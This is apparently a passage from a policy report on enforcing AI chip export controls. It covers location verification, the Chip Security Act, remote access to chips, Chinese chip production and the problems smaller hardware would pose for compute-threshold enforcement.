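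The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations and checks on buyers abroad. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the bureau had no reliable way to know where chips went after their first export. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in suspicious shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Investigators can use these devices to expose a particular smuggling ring, but not to keep track of millions of chips.

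BIS is also short of staff, according to CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). For years Nvidia, the company best placed to help, denied that there was a problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). This was his first such acknowledgement, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

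### CSET's assessment of location checks

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, assessed methods regulators might use to locate exported chips. It covered inspections in person, by mail and by video; inventory software; and three ways of locating a chip electronically. It judged each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

Only physical inspection and "ping-based" location verification, which times signals between a chip and trusted servers, met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Satellite positioning, for example, is easy to fake, and its signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls, according to Transformer.

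CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Pings also scale better with the number of chips. CSET therefore recommends a ping-based system, with a few physical inspections to follow up its leads.

The electronics for location verification should be fairly cheap. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure would buy only about 400 H100s at their 2023 price. CSET calls the overall cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial".

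CSET concludes that location checks would help investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. A ping can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even a small network delay makes the estimate less precise. Voltgrid also cites a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location.

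An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which is what enforcing export controls mostly requires. It is much less useful for enforcing a compute threshold, because a regulator would need to know whether thousands of chips are working together in one building or are spread across several unconnected buildings nearby.

CSET also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. A certified third party would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. BIS would at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, and could require a particular one after a trial period.

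### The Chip Security Act

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and that a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

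On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including the chip measures in the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) confirms the endorsement. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was likely to become law but had not yet done so, and congressional leaders had not released the final text.

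The same package would include two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Beijing has objected to the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

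The Chip Security Act allows inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting each company choose the most appropriate method. But if the Commerce Department accepted a company's own statement about where its chips are, the checks could be weaker than either of the two methods that CSET found adequate.

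Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced. Smugglers have already used advance notice to copy serial numbers. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the committee's text at length.

The deadlines are also long. The Commerce Department would have a year to require basic security measures, compared with 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger measures and up to two more to require them. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the stronger measures might not arrive until the end of 2030. The department could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but would not have to. Such a record would be the start of a registry that a later treaty could use.

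The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that in private Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

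Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On 30 November the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Nvidia has not set a starting date or said what will happen to a provider that refuses.

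The industry's objection still has some merit, because a tool that works for willing customers may fail against smugglers. According to Voltgrid, the tool's signed reports work only on Blackwell and Rubin chips, which excludes the H100. However, Transformer describes a successful demonstration of delay-based location checks on H100s, so older chips may support some form of tracking.

Companies also worry that foreign customers will avoid chips they suspect are used to spy on them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would protect privacy but make the system less useful to a regulator who wants a full list of chips. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the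 licence before the chip could connect.

### Legal remote access

Under the rules Grunewald describes, Chinese developers can generally rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies this way. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

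IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. Export controls have concentrated on location, whereas a compute threshold depends on use. A rented chip in Malaysia would pass a location check regardless of who was using it or for what. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

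### Chinese chips

A registry of American chips would also miss the ones China makes itself. US officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Its Ascend 910C is roughly comparable to the H100, so a year's production might be enough for about seven threshold-sized runs at once. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its output of AI chips in 2026. If Huawei tripled its own output, it would make up to 600,000 chips that year.

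Manufacturing remains China's main obstacle, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. US restrictions on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive, and Chinese chips also have less reliable software. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. CSET finds that Chinese toolmakers are steadily gaining market share but that lithography is still among their weakest areas.

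Selling China more American chips does not seem to have changed its plan to replace American technology. The United States began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have since entered the mainland. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the policy helps Chinese companies train models in the short term without slowing the replacement effort.

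Controls on fabs have also failed at times. CSIS describes allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain about two million chips from TSMC, a closely watched manufacturer in Taiwan. That is several times the number US officials thought Huawei could make in 2025.

Huawei's chips are large, use a lot of power and come from a small number of factories, so inspectors could count them with existing methods. The obstacle is political, because China has no obligation to report them to Washington or let American inspectors in. A treaty could create that obligation, but a purely American registry would become less complete as Chinese production grew, even if computing hardware never got smaller.

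### Enforcement of training thresholds

The smuggling cases all concern export law, and none involves a regulator detecting or penalising a breach of a training-compute threshold. Regulators have had little time to bring such a case, since they could not enforce any of the current threshold laws before 2026.

Such a breach would also be harder to prove than smuggling. An export violation is complete once a restricted chip reaches the wrong country. But the EU and the states allow developers to train above their thresholds, so a regulator that found the chips would still have to show that a run exceeded the threshold and that the developer then failed to report it, assess its risks or meet some other duty.

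A treaty that banned large runs would need a way to check what chips are doing. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says the technical tools for this are not ready to deploy. A pause agreed today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off.

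### How smaller hardware would change enforcement

Export enforcement works best against large operations. BIS aims to disrupt big smuggling rings and does not expect to catch every chip, which is sensible when a threshold-sized run takes about 29,000 H100s. If silicon chips reached their estimated efficiency limit and designers packed as much computing as possible into each one, the same run might take only 57 chips. C4ADS found almost exactly that many restricted chips in six months of Chinese procurement records, a quantity that hardly matters today.

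Some of the warning signs would also disappear if chips reached the estimated efficiency limit. The servers that OBON reportedly bought needed more than 100 megawatts, which made the order implausible for Thailand. At the limit, the same computing would need about half a megawatt, which a medium-sized site could supply. Investigators would still have invoices and customs declarations, but smaller orders would attract less attention.

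Broken chips would make a small theft even harder to notice. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips stopped responding each year, regulators would have about 200,000 to investigate. Today, 29,000 chips that disappeared from one owner would probably stand out, but 57 would not. Inspectors would need proof that each missing chip had broken, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes.

The enforcement record may understate how well chip tracking could work. BIS has had few staff and no general system for locating chips after export, and the main manufacturer publicly denied that smuggling was happening. A well-funded registry that tracked chips from the factory onward, used random inspections and had the cooperation of the countries involved might do much better, though nobody has tried one on this scale.

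Chip smuggling cases are a poor guide to policing hardware made without fabs, because every smuggled Nvidia chip began as a legal product with a known maker, and investigators could trace it forwards from the sale or backwards from the buyer. Illegal drug laboratories and secret chemical weapons programmes are probably closer precedents, because investigators also have to find where those products are made.
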